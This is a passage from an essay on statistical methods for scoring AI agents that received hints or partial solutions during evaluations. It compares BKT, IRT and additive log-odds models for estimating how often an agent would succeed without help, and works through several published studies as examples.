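Leaving a learning rate in the model causes a different error. *BEAGLE* (2026) uses BKT to make a language model imitate a student, with an initial probability of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.25, a slip of 0.05 and a guess of 0.20. Those settings suit a simulated student who is supposed to learn. But if an evaluator applied them to an agent without memory that failed every run, the probability of the skill would rise from 0.10 to about 0.27 and stay there, and the model would keep predicting a 40% chance of success on each run.

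BKT may still be useful for agents that do keep something between tasks. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores written skills for an agent and keeps a probability for each, based on the results of verified attempts. It uses these probabilities to decide whether to revise, split, shorten or drop a skill. A learning term is reasonable there, but a bad revision could make a skill worse, and standard BKT can't represent that because it has no forgetting.

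Item response theory (IRT) is a more natural starting point than BKT for an agent that doesn't change. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, note that BKT was designed for data that follow learners over time and IRT for data from a single period. They also show that the long-run distribution of answers under BKT corresponds to an IRT model.

### One log scored four ways

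Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It solves four alone, three after one hint each, and one after receiving part of the solution code. It fails the other two. The table shows the score for these results under each of four rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only unaided successes count | 4 / 10 | 0.40 |
| Duolingo-style weights: 2 alone, 1 with help, 0 for failure | (4 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 20 | 0.60 |
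| 0.1 off per hint, with the code counted as three hints | (4 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.7) / 10 | 0.74 |
| Every success counts | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |

The Duolingo-style score treats all ten tasks as equally informative and leaves out the separate trait for taking hints, which can't be estimated from a single agent's log. Counting the code as three hints is arbitrary. If the code earned no credit, the third score would be 0.67.

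These scores are not success probabilities, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the agent would solve 74% of similar tasks alone. The 0.40 is an estimate of the unaided success rate only if the agent tried all ten tasks alone before getting any help. Even then, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74% because there are only ten tasks.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had picked four tasks at random and helped with them from the start. The agent would never have had a chance to solve those four alone. Its unaided record would be four successes and two failures, or 0.67, so the score of 0.40 would be too low.

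BKT without learning exaggerates this difference. With the values above, and counting the success that used the code as no evidence, it predicts an unaided success rate of 0.86 if the evaluator gave the help from the start and 0.20 if the agent got help only after failing alone. A useful log therefore has to record whether each piece of help came before or after an unaided attempt.

The choice of rule can also change which agent ranks higher. A second agent that solves five of the ten tasks alone and fails the other five even with help would score 0.50 under all four rules. It would beat the first agent when only unaided successes count and lose under the other three rules. The two agents tie when the average credit for a helped success is 0.25. Someone worried about what an agent could do without a user should choose the unaided score, while a user who can supply the hints and code will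 get more tasks solved with the first agent.

An evaluator who added help only after failures can avoid choosing a discount by reporting the success rate at each level of help. For example, the agent might have solved 40% of tasks alone, 70% with at most one hint and 80% when it could also get code. The reader can then use the figure that matches the help that will be available. This doesn't work when the agent never succeeded alone in testing and the reader wants to know whether its true unassisted success rate is 5% or 0.05%.

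### Calibrating the effect of help

An evaluator could estimate that unaided rate by measuring how much the help is worth on easier tasks, as follows:

1. Choose tasks that the agent solves alone often enough to measure, say in 10% to 90% of runs.
2. Before each run, reset the agent and decide at random whether to give it the help.
3. Fit the model: log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + help effect. The last term applies only to runs with help.
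4. Run the harder tasks with the same kind of help, convert the success rate to log-odds and subtract the help effect.

With only one agent, the data can't separate its ability from a task's difficulty, but the calculation needs only the difference between them. The random choice in step 2 prevents the selection effect that made hints look harmful in tutoring data. The evaluator doesn't need a control hint like the one Hong and colleagues used, because any gain from simply having more text to read would also disappear when the agent works alone. The right amount to subtract is therefore the hint's total effect.

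Suppose an agent solves a calibration task in 30% of runs alone and 60% with a hint. The help effect is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.3 / 0.7) = 0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25

If the agent solves a harder task 20% of the time with the same kind of hint, its unaided log-odds are −1.39 − 1.25 = −2.64, a success rate of 6.7%.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect, as the next table shows.

| Success rate with help | Unaided rate if the effect is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 |
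|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 17% |

A hundred runs with the hint and a hundred without on that one calibration task would put the effect between about 0.67 and 1.84. The unaided estimate for the harder task would then range from 4% to 11%, even if the evaluator knew the assisted rate of 20% exactly. More calibration tasks would narrow the range.

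The model also needs a separate difficulty for each task. Suppose the agent solves one task 5% of the time and another 95% of the time, and a hint adds 2 to the log-odds on both. The success rates become 28% and 99%, so the average rises from 50% to 64%. An evaluator who pooled the two tasks would calculate an effect of 0.56 instead of 2 and greatly overestimate what the agent could do alone on a hard task. Estimating separate difficulties is easy with agents because the evaluator can run the same task many times under each condition.

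### Does the effect stay the same on harder tasks?

The last step assumes that help adds the same amount to the log-odds on hard tasks as on easy ones. Some evidence from language models supports this, though none of it comes from agents doing long tasks.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. They repeated each question hundreds of times to measure how often the model chose that answer in each case. On average, the hint raised the log-odds of that answer by about the same amount whether the model's unaided chance of choosing it was 10% or 90%.

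This supports the additive model, but the effect varied widely between questions, so an average may be badly wrong for any one task. The hints also named an answer, often a wrong one, so the study measured how much models follow suggestions rather than how well they use help. The constant shift holds for unaided rates between 10% and 90%, but evaluators would mainly use this procedure for rates below 10%.

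Two other studies fitted curves to the amount of help. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) gave a small model hints of different lengths on 100 training problems. An S-shaped curve from IRT explained 93% of the variation in accuracy and fitted much better than a straight line. The researchers wanted to choose hints that would make problems suitably difficult for training and did not try to estimate what the model could do alone.

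*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accuracy as a function of hint level and model size. More help affected accuracy much as a larger model did, and the amount of help equivalent to a given increase in model size was the same at every level of accuracy. This is the closest published result to a fitted estimate of how much help is worth. However, it measures that worth in terms of model size and uses average benchmark scores, and individual tasks may behave differently.

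Some evidence also suggests that a hint's effect can hold on new tasks. Weston and colleagues gave three Claude models a strategy for dealing with an inaccurate simulator, then repeated the experiment on fresh tasks, following a plan they had set in advance. The models again improved by similar amounts, with results 1.7 to 2.2 times as good as without the hint. But the fresh tasks came from the same generator and were meant to be about as hard as the originals. Another one-paragraph hint, which asked the models to allow for more uncertainty, did not help, so an evaluator can't apply the same discount to all short hints.

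Hong and colleagues' visual puzzles show how badly the procedure can fail. The next table converts their results with the rule hint into effects on the log-odds.

| Puzzle type | Solved alone | Solved with the rule | Help effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial manipulation | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.9 |
| Recognising a code or wordplay | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.9 |
| Logic and planning | 3.7% | 22.2% | 2.0 |
| Finding a rule from examples | 0% | 85.2% | No finite estimate |

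Calibrating on the spatial puzzles, the natural choice because the models solved them most often alone, overestimates unaided success on the rule-finding puzzles. The hint's effect on the spatial puzzles was 0.9 in log-odds. Subtracting that from the 85.2% assisted success rate on the rule-finding puzzles predicts an unaided rate of 70%, but the models solved none in 27 unaided attempts. The hint supplied exactly what the rule-finding puzzles were testing, while on the spatial puzzles the models could often see the rule for themselves.

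In AgentCyberRange, the effect of each level of help also depended on the type of task. The first level raised the share of web targets reached in at least one of three runs by an average of 12.1 percentage points, and the second added 3.3. On the network tasks, Liu and colleagues report that the first level added nothing and the second added 13.4 points. An evaluator who calibrated the discount for each level on one set of tasks would get both discounts wrong on the other.

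The error can go the other way when a task needs two abilities and the help improves only one of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 models on 1,040 planning questions. They compared a model in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another with one in which both abilities are necessary:

chance of success = chance of passing the first requirement × chance of passing the second

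With two abilities, the multiplied version predicted held-out answers better than the additive one. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge the immediate effects of actions, but hardly changed the ability to work out which states are reachable.

Suppose a hint raises the chance of passing the first requirement from 20% to 80% and doesn't affect the second. If the agent passes the second requirement 95% of the time on the calibration tasks, the hint raises its success rate from 19% to 76%, an increase of 2.6 in log-odds. If it passes the second requirement only 5% of the time on the harder tasks, the hint raises its success rate from 1% to 4%. Subtracting 2.6 from the log-odds of 4% gives an estimate of 0.3%, less than a third of the true unaided rate, and for a dangerous ability such an underestimate would be the more serious mistake.

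The effect of help can be negative. The agent in *InnovatorBench* did worse on several types of research task when it had the reference solution, and Fan and colleagues found many mathematics problems that a model solved with a short hint but not with a longer one. The additive model can represent a negative effect, but it can't represent one that is positive on easy tasks and negative on hard ones unless the evaluator adds a term that lets the effect vary with difficulty.

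### The nearest fitted models of agents

No one appears to have published an evaluation that randomly assigns help to agents, fits a model of its effect and tests that model on harder tasks. Evaluators have fitted similar models to agents' results, but without a term for hints. They have also run hint experiments, but did not fit such a model to the results.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, comes closest in method. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, prompts and further tries. Bulut fitted

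log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

where the pair term is whatever a particular combination adds beyond its two parts. The same structure could hold a help effect, with a further term for how well the help suits a particular agent or task.

One of the datasets had 62,682 attempts at 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a computer terminal. Differences between models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 8%, and particular pairings of the two for 4%. The pairing term was statistically necessary, so the effects of model and scaffold don't simply add up, but they come close. When Bulut left out one run at a time and predicted its success rate from other runs with the same model and the same scaffold, the average error was 4.1 percentage points.

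That is encouraging for a calibrated help effect only if help is as consistent as scaffolds are. In Bulut's simulations, raising the standard deviation of the pair term from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the prediction error from about 5 points to 14 or 15. The hint effects on the visual puzzles differed by more than 1 between types. Teams also choose which model to put in which scaffold, so the leaderboard data are observational and the fitted effects aren't causal.

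*Agent psychometrics* (2026) had already split an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part, but did not include the pair term. It lists partial-credit and graded models as future work, which would be one way to include successes that needed help.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) deliberately varied the conditions. Its statistical model covers two language models and includes the number of tokens, access to tools, the agent's prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the agent's output is. Changing the prompt and removing individual tools had no significant effect. The same approach could estimate the effect of a hint if the evaluator also varied whether the agent got one.

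We can't tell from the published results of Zhang and colleagues' Cybench whether guidance helped or hurt the models. Eight models tried 40 tasks both with and without guidance, and found 35 flags in 320 attempts with it and 31 in 320 without it. If we treat the attempts as independent, the effect of guidance on the log-odds is 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.6.

To test a rule properly, an evaluator would calibrate it on tasks that an agent solves alone 30% to 90% of the time, then use it to predict the agent's unaided rate on tasks that it solves about 5% of the time. With 400 unaided runs of one of the harder tasks, the evaluator could measure a 5% rate to within about two percentage points and compare it with the prediction. If the predictions were right for several kinds of task and several agents, the evaluator would have some basis for using the rule on tasks too hard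 to check. Even then, the evaluator would be extrapolating from success rates of 5% to much lower ones.
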